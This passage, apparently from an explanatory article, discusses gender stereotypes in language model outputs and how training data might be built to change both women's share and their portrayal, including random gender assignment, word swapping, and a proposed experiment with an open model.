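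When asked to describe the typical users of these places, the same models mostly avoided gender, even though it would have been informative, and their profiles matched real-world tendencies only 5 to 20 percent of the time. Yet they relied on gender in a decision where the researchers considered it irrelevant.

### What counterbalancing data would need to contain

Adding female names and pronouns to the data can raise women's share, but changing how women are portrayed also requires breaking the link between gender and description. The most direct way is to write the descriptions before choosing the gender. A developer could describe several thousand engineers who differ in their work, temperament, family life, failures and hobbies, and assign each a gender at random in the target proportion. Men and women would then get the same mix of descriptions, apart from chance differences.

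Two-sided word swapping has a similar effect on existing text because each description appears once with each gender. But when another model writes stories about women, the stories can pass on that model's stereotypes, such as GPT-4o-mini's mentors with imposter syndrome.

The findings on software engineers suggest that such a set should include women who fix bugs, play video games and have never won an award, and men who mentor beginners or doubt their own ability. The *SPAGBias* stories suggest that women should also perform the actions, not just hold the leading role. The set should also include men in caring occupations whose stories aren't only about being a man in that job.

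Counterbalancing data also needs to show variety within each group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that post-training data can flatten a group into a one-dimensional portrayal. Replacing one fixed portrayal with its opposite would not solve that problem.

Random assignment works badly for history but much better for invented people in present-day settings. A biography of a woman who joined an engineering firm in 1960 may be misleading if it leaves out the obstacles she faced, and Mickel and colleagues caution that methods which remove differences between groups can erase such context. The bedtime-story result suggests that a developer who wants to change stories should train on stories rather than short test sentences.

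Finkley and colleagues describe "gendertuning", a method that rewrites stereotyped phrases, for example changing "women in the kitchen" to "men in the kitchen". Esposito and colleagues varied the clothing and locations in their training pictures, and Derner and colleagues trained models on stories about women. Neither of these last two studies compared how the outputs portrayed women and men.

Published experiments that vary share and portrayal separately in the training data and measure both in the output are hard to find. One would be fairly cheap to run with an open model. Researchers could train one copy on ordinary generated stories about women and men in equal numbers, and another on the same stories with the genders reassigned at random. If both copies reached the same share of women but only the second described women and men in similar ways, the difference would come from the content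 of the stories. The test should include occupations missing from the training data, because a model could learn varied portrayals of engineers but keep its old portrayals of pilots.
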